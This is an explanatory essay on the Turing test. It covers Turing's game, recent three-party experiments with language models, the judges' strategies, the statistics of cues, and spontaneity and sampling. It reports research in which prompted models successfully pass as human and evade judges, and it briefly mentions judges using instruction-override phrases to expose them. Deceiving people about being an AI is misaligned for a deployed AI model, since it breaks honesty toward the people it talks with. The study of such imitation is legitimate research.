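# Which human conversational abilities are hard for software to imitate, and how judges detect them

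## The test, and what it means for an ability to resist imitation

The Turing test is a test in which a judge converses by text with hidden partners and must decide which of them is human. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he found too vague to investigate. He also listed things that sceptics said no machine would ever do, such as learn from experience, make mistakes, enjoy strawberries and cream, or have a sense of humour. Judges today look for similar features: spontaneity, keeping track of what was said earlier, personal memories, the experience of having a body, casual style, and natural timing. Programs with suitable instructions now pass the standard text version of the test. So the questions for each feature are whether machines lack it or have a version that differs from the human one, and whether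 anyone notices the difference.

### The game and its modern forms

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, starts with a game for three people. A man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y and must work out which is which by asking questions. The answers are typed, ideally by teleprinter, so that the interrogator can't judge by voice. The man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly, while the woman tries to help, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to answer truthfully. Then a machine takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will "decide wrongly as often" as before.

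Read literally, Turing's test compares how often judges are fooled by a man posing as a woman with how often they are fooled by a machine posing as a human. Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) ran the test this way in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, with no time limit, and analysed 37 rounds of each game. The machine would have passed only if judges did no better against it than against the men. All but one of the judges picked out the machine, GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model now several generations old.

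Most researchers leave out the man and the woman and use the now-standard three-party test. The judge (many papers keep the word "interrogator") talks to two witnesses, one human and one machine, and both try to pass for human. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), the judge had two chat windows side by side, sent the first message in each, and could exchange messages of up to 300 characters for five minutes. Neither witness saw the other's conversation. The judge then said which witness was human, rated their confidence, and gave a reason. A machine's win rate is the share of games in which the judge picks it as the human, and guessing at random would give it 50%.

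The five-minute limit comes from Turing, who predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning. Organisers of a 2014 contest at the University of Reading used that figure as a pass mark when they announced that "Eugene Goostman", a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed. Temtsin and colleagues object that Turing meant the figure as a forecast and that his scoring rule was the comparison with the man and the woman.

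The two-party test also comes from Turing. In a 1952 BBC radio discussion, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, he replaced the single interrogator with a jury that questions one witness at a time. The jury judges "quite a number of times", and sometimes the witness is a real man. The machine passes if it fools a considerable proportion of the jury. According to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, he allowed the jury to ask anything and the machine to use "all sorts of tricks so as to appear more man-like". The Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest, began with the two-party form in 1991 and changed to three parties in 2004.

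Giunti (2025), in *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, argues that both forms of the test are valid but have different methodological implications. They differ in what a score of 50% means. In a two-party test, it means that judges took the machine for a human half the time. How impressive that is depends on how often they take real people for humans, which is well below 100%. Temtsin and colleagues review a two-party experiment in which judges accepted GPT-4 as human in 54% of conversations and real people in 67%. Although GPT-4 scored above 50%, those rates would make judges right about 56% of the time with equal numbers of people and machines, which is slightly better than chance.

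In a three-party test the judge cannot call both witnesses human, or both machines. A suspicious judge and a trusting one face the same forced choice, so their general leanings drop out. Jones and Bergen add that the judge compares the machine with an actual person instead of a mental picture of one, and knows for certain that exactly one of the two is a machine. They conclude that a machine with a high two-party score is easy to mistake for a human, whereas one that reaches 50% against a real person is indistinguishable from one. (By these judges, in the time they had. The qualification matters for much of what follows.)

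Judges who don't try will also produce a 50% win rate, so Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, as a check. Judges spotted it well above chance, so they could detect at least one machine. A win rate far above 50%, such as the 73% that one model reached, is hard to describe as indistinguishability, since judges were sorting the witnesses quite consistently but swapping the labels. Anyone who reversed all their verdicts would have been right 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ in how human they seem, so one real person could beat another in the same way.

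### Language models and persona prompts

The machines in recent tests are large language models. Developers train these programs on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train them further to hold conversations. As a witness, the model produces each message from the conversation so far and from a prompt, a set of written instructions that the judge doesn't see. In their minimal prompt, Jones and Bergen told the model that a Turing test was about to begin and that its goal was to convince the judge it was human. They also gave it facts about the game and recent news. In a persona prompt, researchers also tell the model what character to play and how to write. Jones and Bergen's described a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

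GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games with the persona and 36% without it, although the underlying program was the same. Much of what gave it away under the minimal prompt was therefore behaviour it could change but didn't change unless instructed. Jones and Bergen infer that even very capable models cannot easily identify, without instructions, which behaviour will look human. The wording of a persona may matter too. Temtsin and colleagues instructed GPT-4-Turbo to play a student but to answer "in formal language", which seems an odd way for a student to chat. Their study also used a different model, different judges and no time limit, so comparing the two studies can't show how much the formality affected the result.

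### Three things "hard to imitate" can mean

People who say that machines cannot imitate some ability may have any of three claims in mind:

- Programs cannot produce it.
- Programs produce something measurably different from what people produce.
- Judges can notice the difference.

A program can lack a human ability without its conversation showing it, and its conversation can differ from a person's without a judge noticing. Turing's example of enjoying strawberries illustrates both. Even if a program with no mouth cannot enjoy strawberries, the judge receives only text, and the program's remarks about them might match people's on everything anyone could count. If programs instead mentioned sweetness in 60% of such remarks and people in 50% (both figures are invented), someone with ten thousand transcripts would easily find the difference, but a judge who asks one question about fruit in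 a five-minute chat would not.

A difference that judges notice is also weak evidence that a program lacks an ability, because judges often notice things the program can avoid, as the persona results indicate.

A difference between human and machine text can be measurable without judges noticing it. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) uses "encoding" for the information about the source that a text contains and "readout" for what a judge extracts from it. When a judge cannot tell people from machines, either the texts overlap too closely to reveal their source (a failure of encoding) or the judge misses information that is there (a failure of readout). A win rate alone cannot show which failure occurred. Zhao and colleagues found signs of a readout failure, as human judges kept giving weight to the length of an answer after length had stopped distinguishing the newer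 model from people.

A weakness of "measurably different" is that it depends on what somebody chose to measure. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) had 21 people write opinion pieces with the help of a chatbot and warned about half of them that a detector would scan the result. Judges then compared the pieces in pairs and chose the one "written by a human". They picked the warned writer's piece in 54% of 1,999 comparisons, although the two groups of texts showed no measured difference on any feature Tabach extracted. The judges may have responded to a real difference that those features missed, but all the comparisons drew on the same 21 writers, so a few unusually natural pieces could also produce a preference of that size. Every writer had a chatbot, so the study did not compare human writing with machine writing. It does show that finding no measured difference is not the same as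 finding no difference.

### Cues and what they are worth

A cue is a feature of a conversation that a judge takes as evidence for a human or a machine. It is diagnostic if it occurs at different rates in human and machine conversation, and its likelihood ratio expresses how diagnostic it is:

$$\frac{P(\text{cue} \mid \text{human})}{P(\text{cue} \mid \text{machine})}$$

A cue is evidence for a human if its ratio is above 1 and for a machine if it is below 1. If the ratio is exactly 1, the cue doesn't help a judge tell the two apart, even if it seems very human.

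Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of human conversations contain a typo and 10% of machine conversations do, a ratio of 3. A judge who sees a typo multiplies the prior odds that the writer is human by this ratio, so even odds become 3 to 1, or a 75% chance. If someone then uses a persona prompt to make the machine produce typos, and its rate rises to 40%, the ratio falls to 0.75. A typo is now mild evidence for a machine, and a judge who still treats typos as a sign of a human will do worse than chance.

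| Invented figures | Before the persona prompt | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Human conversations with a typo | 30% | 30% |
| Machine conversations with a typo | 10% | 40% |
| Likelihood ratio of a typo | 3 | 0.75 |
| Chance that a writer with a typo is human, from even odds | 75% | 43% |
| Accuracy of a judge who goes by typos alone | 60% | 45% |

The bottom row may be a surprise. A ratio of 3 sounds strong, but most conversations in the example contain no typo, and then the judge has little to go on. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, gives the general rule. If people and machines are equally common, the smallest error rate that any judge can reach is

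$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{TV})$$

where TV, the total variation, measures how far apart the human and machine distributions lie, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). For a single cue that is either present or absent, TV is just the difference between the two rates. Here that is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20, which leaves an error of 40%. No amount of cleverness gets a judge below that figure on typos alone. More evidence might. If two cues are independent their ratios multiply, so two cues with a ratio of 3 together give 9. Independence is a lot to ask, though, when one persona prompt can bring in slang, lower-case letters and typos all at once.

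The starting odds matter as much as the ratio. If only one witness in ten were human, the typo with a ratio of 3 would raise the chance that a witness is human from 10% to 25%. A three-party test fixes the starting odds. In a two-party test the judge may have to guess them, and on the open internet nobody knows them.

A likelihood ratio is also specific to the people, machine and prompt it was measured with, and it may not carry over to others. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven AI-text detectors on 91 human-written English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the essays as machine-written. Several early detectors relied, directly or indirectly, on how predictable a text is to a language model, and people writing in a second language often write predictably. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays'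 vocabulary, the false alarm rate fell to about 12%, so machine editing made the essays look more human. In Schnell's account, predictability was a real sign of machine writing, but it could also come from writing in a second language.

Those detectors had only a finished text, whereas a judge in a Turing test can ask another question. Schnell treats this as a change in the experiment itself, because a good questioner picks questions that people and machines will answer differently, which raises TV, and chooses each new question based on the last answer. A cue's usefulness therefore depends partly on whether the judge knows how to elicit it.

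### Human marks that are not abilities

Under the definition above, a cue can be a human weakness. Slowness and inaccuracy in arithmetic are excellent cues, and Turing remarks that a man who pretended to be a machine would give himself away at once because of them. In one of his specimen exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The witness pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621 instead of the correct 105721.

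Ignorance works the same way. Verdicts that cited a witness's lack of knowledge were among the most accurate in Jones and Bergen's study, and one judge explained a choice with "They didn't know something that any AI should know." Carelessness is another example. Zhao and colleagues found more typos in the human answers than in the machine ones. Language models fall short on these features because their training text covers far more than any one person has read, and they spell better than most people.

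To fake such marks, a machine has to make mistakes that a person would make and have gaps in its knowledge where a person would have them. A witness who can explain an obscure point of tax law but has never heard of a famous singer does not have the gaps expected of a person. Choosing suitable gaps takes some grasp of what ordinary people know, and that does look like an ability. Turing made a similar point about arithmetic. To critics who thought that "deadly accuracy" would unmask the machine, he replied that a machine programmed for the game would make mistakes on purpose, but he expected a faulty machine to be exposed by an unsuitable choice of mistake.

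## What judges ask, what they go by, and how often they are right

Judges come to a Turing test with ideas about what people have and machines lack, and those ideas guide their questions and verdicts. Psychologists have also studied these ideas in experiments that don't need a machine.

### What people believe is distinctively human

McCoy and Ullman (2018), in *A Minimal Turing Test*, reduced the conversation to a single word. They asked people online to imagine that they and a smart robot were before a judge who couldn't see either of them. The judge asks each for one word from an English dictionary and guesses which is human. The one the judge picks as human will live, and the other will die.

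The 936 people in the final sample gave 428 different words. The most common was "love", given by 134 people, about one in seven, followed by "compassion" (33), "human" (30) and "please" (25). McCoy and Ullman grouped the other words by meaning, using a program that treats words as similar if they appear in similar contexts in large bodies of text. The largest group was bodily functions and profanities, with 196 answers, followed by life and death (169), faith and forgiveness (140), emotions (74) and food (68).

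Three raters then coded each word using a distinction from research on how people think about other minds. "Experience" covers feeling, such as hunger, pain, joy and embarrassment, while "agency" covers thinking and doing, such as planning, memory and self-control. The raters agreed with one another only fairly well. By majority verdict, 40% of the participants had given an experience word and 7% an agency word.

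McCoy and Ullman took the most frequent word from each of ten groups and made all 45 possible pairs. Each of 2,084 new participants saw one pair and picked the word they thought came from a human. On average, 70% of the judges who saw a pair chose the same word. "Love", "mercy" and "compassion" did well, but the most convincing word was "poop", perhaps because it provokes an emotion while "love" only refers to one. "Robot" did worst. "Human" also did badly, although it was the third most popular choice among contestants. McCoy and Ullman suggest that judges, unlike those contestants, reasoned that a robot could easily come up with "human" too. Across the ten words, popularity among contestants had little or no relation to how convincing a word was (a rank correlation of 0.18, which could be chance).

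McCoy and Ullman also work out what an ideal player would do. An ideal judge rates a word by its likelihood ratio, which is how likely the judge thinks a human is to say it divided by how likely the judge thinks a machine is to say it. A contestant should pick the word with the highest ratio in the judge's view, whatever the opponent is likely to say. Since people supplied every word in the study and no machine competed, no judge could be right or wrong. The results therefore describe people's beliefs, and the threat of death probably affected some of the answers, perhaps including "please" and "mercy". They suggest that people are not very good at guessing what will convince somebody else that they are human, which a human witness has to do.

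These beliefs can also shift with the news. Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, two psychologists then at Stanford, listed ten human attributes they thought people shared with AI, including using logic, using language, communicating and remembering things. They listed another ten they thought were distinctive to humans, including having a sense of humour, a personality, beliefs, desires and relationships. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) gives the full list. When Santoro and Monin asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each, the respondents rated humans slightly higher on the shared attributes and much higher on the distinctive ones, with humans ahead on all 20.

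About 800 other people then read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees, and rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who had read about AI gave the distinctive attributes higher ratings. In a further experiment, simply telling participants that AI was improving raised these ratings too. Santoro and Monin had also expected people to downgrade the attributes that AI shares, such as logic, but this didn't happen. In their summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they call the shift the "AI effect" and note that they collected the data in the months before ChatGPT made language models widely known. It is an open question whether the effect is larger or smaller among people who now use such models every day.

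A judge who follows this shift will ask less about logic and more about personality and feelings. This seems a natural response to machines that are good at logic, but it may not help the judge identify them. Most of the distinctive attributes are inner states or parts of a life outside the conversation. The judge sees only what a witness writes about them, and language models have been trained on an enormous amount of human writing about love and relationships.

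### A thousand five-minute games

Jones and Bergen's three-party test shows what judges do with such beliefs. They recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego, with a mean age of 21, and 158 people from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, with a mean age of 39. Each participant was meant to play eight rounds, four as judge and four as human witness, always with people from their own group. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained, with a median length of eight messages over 4.2 minutes, so most judges had room for only a handful of questions.

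The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and older GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, which mostly rephrases a user's words as questions. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa ran with and without the persona prompt.

| Machine witness | Win rate with students | Win rate with Prolific participants | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
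| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The strength of the evidence varies a good deal from row to row. GPT-4.5 with the persona won significantly more than half its games in both groups, so these judges clearly failed to pick out the human. The evidence is weaker for LLaMa with the students. It won 49 of 108 games, which Jones and Bergen count as a pass because it is not significantly below 50%. But a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to 55%, so the result is compatible with students being able to spot LLaMa almost two times in three. The results for the models without a persona in the Prolific group are similarly uncertain, because each model played only about 70 games.

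Students did better than Prolific participants against all six witnesses. Jones and Bergen think the reason may be common ground, which is what two speakers both know and know that they share. A student can check whether a witness knows the latest slang or where people eat lunch on campus. The groups also differed in age and other ways, so this is only one possible explanation. Students still chose GPT-4.5 as the human over a fellow student in 69% of games.

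GPT-4.5 without the persona did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group, despite some sixty years of progress between them. Jones and Bergen looked at the conversations and found that many judges had chosen ELIZA because it didn't behave like an AI, so carelessness may not fully explain its 23%. One judge explained that "they were sarcastic", and another wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude." These judges mistook ELIZA for a person because they expected a machine to be polite and helpful.

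Jones and Bergen use the same idea to explain how a machine can seem more human than real people do. Because judges can't observe humanness directly, they compare each witness with their own ideas of what humans and AIs are like, and a machine can match their idea of a human better than an actual person does. McCoy and Ullman's contestants also had to match a judge's idea of a human, but in Jones and Bergen's study the machine did this better than the people.

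Five minutes may be too short for judges to identify the machine, so Jones and Bergen ran 396 more games with a 15-minute limit, using 205 new Prolific participants and letting nobody finish early. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. The median conversation grew to 22 messages. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games and LLaMa in 56%, while ELIZA's rate fell to 17%.

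The extra time may have helped judges a little. LLaMa won 65% of its five-minute games with Prolific participants and nine points less in the longer games, although a drop that size could be chance with samples of this size. Within the five-minute games, judges who took longer were also more accurate against LLaMa. The gap between GPT-5's 59% and GPT-4.5's 76% is not evidence that time helped, because the model changed along with the time limit. It seems clear that tripling the time did not bring judges up to 50% accuracy against either model. Jones and Bergen leave open whether an hour or several hours would.

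They also looked for people who are especially good at this, but age, knowledge of language models and frequency of chatbot use had no consistent relation to accuracy. Prolific participants improved over their four games as judge in the five-minute study, but students didn't, and nobody learned after a round whether they had been right. Confidence wasn't a reliable guide to accuracy either. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, surer judges were more often correct against ELIZA and GPT-4o but less often correct against GPT-4.5 with the persona.

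### What the judges asked and what they cited

Jones and Bergen studied how judges worked using the messages each judge sent during the game and the reason the judge typed afterwards for the verdict. GPT-4o sorted both into categories, and a game could fall into several at once. In earlier studies, GPT-4o had agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other.

| | Category | Share | What it includes |
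|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Small talk | 61% | How the witness's day went, where they live, what they do |
| Strategy | Social and emotional questions | 50% | Opinions, feelings, humour, human experience, insults |
| Strategy | Asking directly | 19% | Asking whether the witness is human, or accusing it of being a bot |
| Strategy | Situational awareness | 13% | The weather, the time, the surroundings, the game itself |
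| Strategy | Knowledge and reasoning | 12% | Current events, logic, mathematics, specialised knowledge |
| Reason | Linguistic style | 27% | Formality, spelling, length, formatting |
| Reason | Interaction | 23% | Evasiveness, flow, timing, who brings up new topics |

Only about one game in eight touched on anything like the chess, arithmetic and poetry that Turing imagined interrogators asking about. Jones and Bergen suggest that as computers became very good at logic and calculation, people began to see social intelligence as the hardest thing for a machine to imitate. That fits the AI effect reasonably well, but judges may also have made small talk because that is how people usually start a chat with a stranger. Many judges gave no articulate reason for their verdict, writing things like "can just tell".

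Judges rarely used the most accurate strategies. They did best in games where they said something strange, such as random keystrokes or nonsense words, to see how the witness would react. Phrases meant to override a model's instructions were also associated with accurate verdicts. Accuracy was among the lowest in games where judges asked about the weather or about human experience, such as what warmth feels like. Jones and Bergen think questions about human experience do poorly because models can draw on a great deal of training text about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face.

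Judges tended to be right when the reason they gave was how a witness handled questions or a lack of knowledge. One judge noted that a witness "always asks question back". Judges cited style most often, but it was not among the reasons behind the most accurate verdicts.

These results don't translate directly into advice, because judges chose their own strategies. Jones and Bergen point out that the judges who typed nonsense may simply have been good judges, who would have done well with other methods too. Students were more accurate than Prolific participants in games with almost every strategy, which gives this some support because it looks more like a difference between judges than between questions. Judges also choose each message after reading the last reply, so they may save certain moves for witnesses they already suspect. If judges tended to send ELIZA odd messages after a few clumsy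 replies, those messages would look effective even if they contributed nothing. To find out whether a strategy works, researchers would have to assign strategies to judges at random.

Which strategies work also depends on what the designers have prepared the machine for. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), an earlier two-party study, Jones and Bergen found that some of the most effective strategies were to discuss specialised knowledge, to use a language other than English, or to ask about the time and current events, which the model couldn't look up. In the later study, they prepared every language model for several of these strategies by giving it a summary of recent news, a list of hit songs, a home city and the local time. They also told it to say that it didn't recognise languages it wasn't supposed to speak, and to make an educated guess if a judge asked about the weather.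 That last instruction may partly explain why questions about the weather worked poorly.

### Verdicts after every exchange

In Jones and Bergen's games, the judge gave a single verdict at the end, which makes it hard to tell which answer decided it. *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) reports a three-party test in Finnish in which the judge gave a verdict after every exchange. The judge typed a question, saw the answers from a person and ChatGPT 5.2 together, chose the one they thought was human, rated their confidence from 1 to 4 and explained the choice. After at least three exchanges, the judge gave a final verdict on the whole conversation. There was no time limit, and games took between 30 and 100 minutes, partly because each participant was also answering somebody else's questions on the same screen.

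Segersven and Henttonen preregistered a prediction that the machine would fail. Models are trained on much less Finnish than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written standard. Finns also use AI a lot, so they might recognise its style. In earlier imitation games played only by humans, even second-generation Finnish Somalis had found it hard to pass as majority Finns.

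They scored the verdicts with the identification ratio, counting any verdict with the lowest confidence rating as undecided:

$$\frac{\text{correct} - \text{incorrect}}{\text{correct} + \text{incorrect} + \text{undecided}}$$

A ratio of 1 means every verdict was correct, and guessing would give 0. In 36 completed games, 17 final verdicts were correct, 16 were incorrect and 3 were undecided, for a ratio of 0.03. The 178 verdicts on single exchanges gave a ratio of −0.02 (66 correct, 70 incorrect and 42 undecided). The model passed by the criterion Segersven and Henttonen had set beforehand.

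Thirty-six games is a small sample for that kind of conclusion. The reported spread gives a 95% confidence interval for the final ratio of roughly −0.30 to 0.36. At the upper end, judges would be right about 68% of the time if no verdicts were undecided. The experiment rules out Finnish judges nearly always spotting the machine, but not their doing moderately well. Judges have done better than that in other tests, with other models and procedures.

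The two researchers read each exchange and classified the judge's strategy by what the judge based the decision on, which was not always what the judge had asked about. For example, if a judge asked about personal taste but decided by the grammar of the answers, they counted the exchange as linguistic.

| What the judge went by | Exchanges | Identification ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfhood: memories, emotions, tastes, routines | 73 (41%) | 0.14 | .043 |
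| Linguistic: slang, grammar, expressions | 58 (33%) | −0.35 | below .001 |
| Technical: known or presumed traits of language models | 24 (13%) | 0.29 | .059 |
| Situated: signs of a body and physical surroundings | 14 (8%) | 0.00 | not significant |
| Sequential: consistency with earlier answers | 9 (5%) | −0.11 | not significant |

Judges who went by language were wrong much more often than right, mainly because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human and the model could write it. Half of the judges also started with language. The ratio is about zero across all exchanges, but about 0.14 for the 120 that were not linguistic. Segersven and Henttonen conclude that some of the judges' criteria misled them, and that they did not simply miss the differences. That is plausible, although judges may also have turned to grammar in exactly those exchanges where the content gave them no clues.

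The positive results need more caution. Technical probing has the highest ratio, and Segersven and Henttonen describe it in their table as producing "significantly more correct than incorrect identifications". But its p-value is .059, above the usual threshold of .05, and in their text they correctly call it a trend. Selfhood falls below the threshold, but its entry in the same table lacks the word "significantly", so the two descriptions may have been swapped. The p-values also seem to come from comparing each strategy with all the other exchanges, including the linguistic ones, in which judges did very badly. A ratio of 0.14 over 73 exchanges, or 0.29 over 24, would be hard to distinguish from guessing. The categories are also somewhat subjective. Working separately, the two researchers disagreed on 69 of the 178 exchanges and settled those by discussion.

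Judges in both the Finnish and American studies relied heavily on style, and the most successful approaches, which exploit how language models work, were uncommon in both. The studies seem to disagree about personal matters, since questions about human experience did badly in the American games and selfhood did somewhat better than average in the Finnish ones. But Jones and Bergen's figure covers what judges asked, while the Finnish one covers what they based their verdicts on. A question about feelings may work poorly if the judge then goes by the punctuation of the answer, and better if the judge considers what the answer says about a particular life. Finnish judges who relied on such evidence at least once were less confident in their final verdicts than those who never did, even though the approach did somewhat better than average.

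### Whether the prompt or the model deserves the credit

GPT-4.5's win rate doubled when Jones and Bergen added a persona. Both conditions included the news summary, the local time and the other background information, so the persona accounts for the difference. In a short description, given in full in the preprint, they instructed the model to be a slightly nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, doesn't know much about the world, and isn't trying very hard to prove anything. They also told it to leave out apostrophes and final full stops, use a little slang, and keep most replies under five words.

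An obvious objection is that the success then belongs to whoever wrote the prompt. People who had studied Turing tests for years worked out what would look human, and the model followed their instructions. They chose this persona after trying five prompts on seven models with visitors to a public website, so human judges' verdicts helped to select the prompt as well as to score it. *Who are you?* (2026) calls the effect in Jones and Bergen's work strongly prompt-dependent and cites their earlier experiments, in which GPT-4 was accepted as human in only 49.7% of games even with its best prompt, against 66% for real people.

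The prompters, however, were not fully in control. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* reports that they often couldn't tell what made a prompt effective, and that small edits had unexpected effects. That sounds more like searching for a good prompt than scripting the model line by line.

In their 2025 preprint, Jones and Bergen dismissed the question of credit as "a distinction without a difference". The 2026 paper replaces that phrase with reasons. Every AI system needs programming or instruction, and ELIZA also follows rules that a person wrote. Without a prompt, a language model would fail for a trivial reason, by admitting that it is an AI. Developers could also train a model to behave permanently as the prompt instructs, and it would be odd if the same conversation counted as a pass for the trained model but not for the prompted one.

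These are good arguments about whether people can tell a machine's conversation from a person's, since someone who meets a convincing fake online gains nothing from learning that a prompt produced its behaviour. They are less convincing about what the model itself can do, and Jones and Bergen concede quite a lot on this point. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models can appear human-like but may be worse at figuring out what that would take.

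A related complaint is that the persona works through superficial tricks of grammar and vocabulary. Jones and Bergen reply that tricks cannot be the whole explanation, because each game compares the machine directly with a real person, and a machine has to do more than look plausible to win most of them. This seems too quick, because if a judge decides by style, a machine with the right style can beat a real person who happens to write in full sentences. The Finnish judges who went by language repeatedly made this kind of error. The replies also have to make sense, but even in a direct comparison, how much style helps a machine depends on what the judges pay attention to. The human witnesses also had no coaching, and Jones and Bergen themselves wonder whether these witnesses would have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

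Segersven and Henttonen had the model write its own prompt. They described the experiment to it and asked for instructions that would make a language model a credible imitator. They used the resulting prompt in every game. It describes a Finn between 18 and 35, a student or working adult, who is used to typing quickly on a phone. It tells the model to try to seem ordinary instead of intelligent or helpful. It allows hesitation, forgetting, evasive answers and mild sarcasm, and warns against lists, balanced analysis, constant friendly validation and understanding everything too quickly.

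This is close to the American researchers' persona of a young, casual person with limited knowledge. It is also a fair description of what usually reveals a chatbot. So a 2026 model apparently can work out much of what it takes to seem human, at least if somebody asks it to do that as a separate task. GPT-4.5 without its persona had to work it out and act on it during the chat. But the 2026 model may have learned the answer from Jones and Bergen's preprint or the discussion around it, since the preprint, with the persona printed in full, had been public for more than a year when the Finnish games took place.

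Segersven and Henttonen don't claim to have removed the researcher. They wrote the request and added one instruction to the prompt, which was to match the length of the human witness's answer. This instruction removed a cue that might have exposed the machine, using information an imitator wouldn't normally have, and they acknowledge that it may have helped. Their main argument for the method is that other researchers can repeat the same request in another language or community, which is hard to do with a persona that depends on one team's knowledge and taste. But they ran no games with a minimal prompt or a human-written persona, so nobody knows how much the model's own advice improved its imitation.

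## Spontaneity

A spontaneous contribution to a conversation is hard to predict from what came before but still fits it. If a judge asks a witness about her weekend and she replies that her grandmother beat her at poker, the reply answers the question, but few people could have guessed it. In everyday use, "spontaneous" also means unplanned, but the definition leaves that out because a judge can't see whether a witness planned a remark.

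People easily confuse spontaneity with randomness, originality and initiative. If a witness answers a question about the weekend with "lampshade", the reply is random, because it is unpredictable but doesn't fit. An old family joke can be spontaneous if it comes at the right moment, because spontaneity depends only on the conversation so far, while originality depends on everything anyone has said before. Initiative means steering the conversation, by changing the subject or volunteering something nobody asked for, and it can be quite predictable. For example, "How about you?" steers the conversation a little but is usually expected.

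### Lady Lovelace's objection

The best-known argument that machines cannot be spontaneous came from the English mathematician Ada Lovelace, more than a century before the Turing test. In her 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished, she wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform.

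Turing replies to Ada Lovelace in his 1950 paper. It takes several steps to get from her remark to the conclusion that machines can't be spontaneous, and he answers most of them.

Lovelace's objection assumes that a machine does only what its instructions make it do. Turing thinks this was a reasonable view of the machines she knew about, but that she had no evidence about machines that learn. A learning machine's instructions determine how it changes in response to teaching, and he expects the teacher to be largely ignorant of what happens inside it.

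The argument also assumes that whoever gives the orders knows what will come of them. Turing rejects this outright. Machines often surprised him, usually because he hadn't worked out what they would do or had calculated carelessly. He blames the mistaken idea that anyone who grasps a fact immediately grasps all its consequences. (A chess player who knows every rule can still walk into a checkmate.)

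A critic could still argue that nothing that follows from instructions is really new. Turing doubts that human work would meet this standard, since an original idea may have grown from something a teacher taught. The critic could also argue that the machine deserves no credit for surprising someone, because the surprise comes from a creative act by the person surprised. Turing answers that being surprised by a person or a book takes the same creative act, so this objection doesn't single out machines.

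These replies work well against the claim that a machine can never surprise anyone. They don't show that a machine can be spontaneous in conversation, because Turing's surprises include results of his own mistakes, and such surprises needn't fit what was said before. Language models make Lovelace's premise harder to apply. Nobody writes the models' replies, and even the people who wrote persona prompts for Turing tests often couldn't tell why one prompt worked better than another.

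### Surprisal

Information theory has a measure of how unexpected something is. *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages*, a 2023 paper on reading, gives the standard definition. The surprisal of a word is

$$-\log_2 p(\text{word} \mid \text{context})$$

where p is the word's probability given everything before it. The unit is the bit, and each extra bit means that the word was half as likely.

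Suppose a judge asks what a witness had for breakfast. If one person in eight would answer "toast", that reply has a surprisal of 3 bits. If one in 1,024 would answer "birthday cake", that reply has a surprisal of 10 bits. A reply's surprisal is the sum of the surprisals of its words. "Birthday" might have a probability of 1/512 (9 bits), and "cake" might then have a probability of 1/2 (1 bit), so nearly all the surprisal comes from the first word.

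Both replies fit the question, and the cake is the more spontaneous one. But a witness could also answer "carburettor", which is nonsense. If about one person in a million would say that, it has 20 bits of surprisal, twice as many as the cake. Surprisal therefore covers only half of the definition. It also depends on who is predicting. A friend who knows that the witness had a birthday yesterday would find the cake much less surprising than the judge does.

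### How a language model samples its words

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the program draws one at random according to those probabilities. The model then calculates new probabilities that take the chosen token into account, and the process repeats until the reply ends. Because each step involves chance, the same question can get different replies, and an unlikely word early on can change the rest of the reply.

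Developers can adjust how adventurous the draw is with a setting called temperature. In effect, the program raises each probability to the power 1/t, where t is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Here is what that does if the model has only three candidate words, with invented probabilities:

| Next word | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
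| toast | 78% | 60% | 47% |
| cereal | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| cake | 2% | 10% | 19% |

Raising a model's temperature to make it more spontaneous also makes it more likely to choose unsuitable words, because most of the tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary don't fit at any given point. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) shows what happens at both extremes when GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, continues a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. When the program searched for the most probable continuation, it got stuck repeating the name of a Mexican university. When it drew freely from all the probabilities, the unicorns became Bolivian cattle, and someone in the story said, "Lunch, marge."

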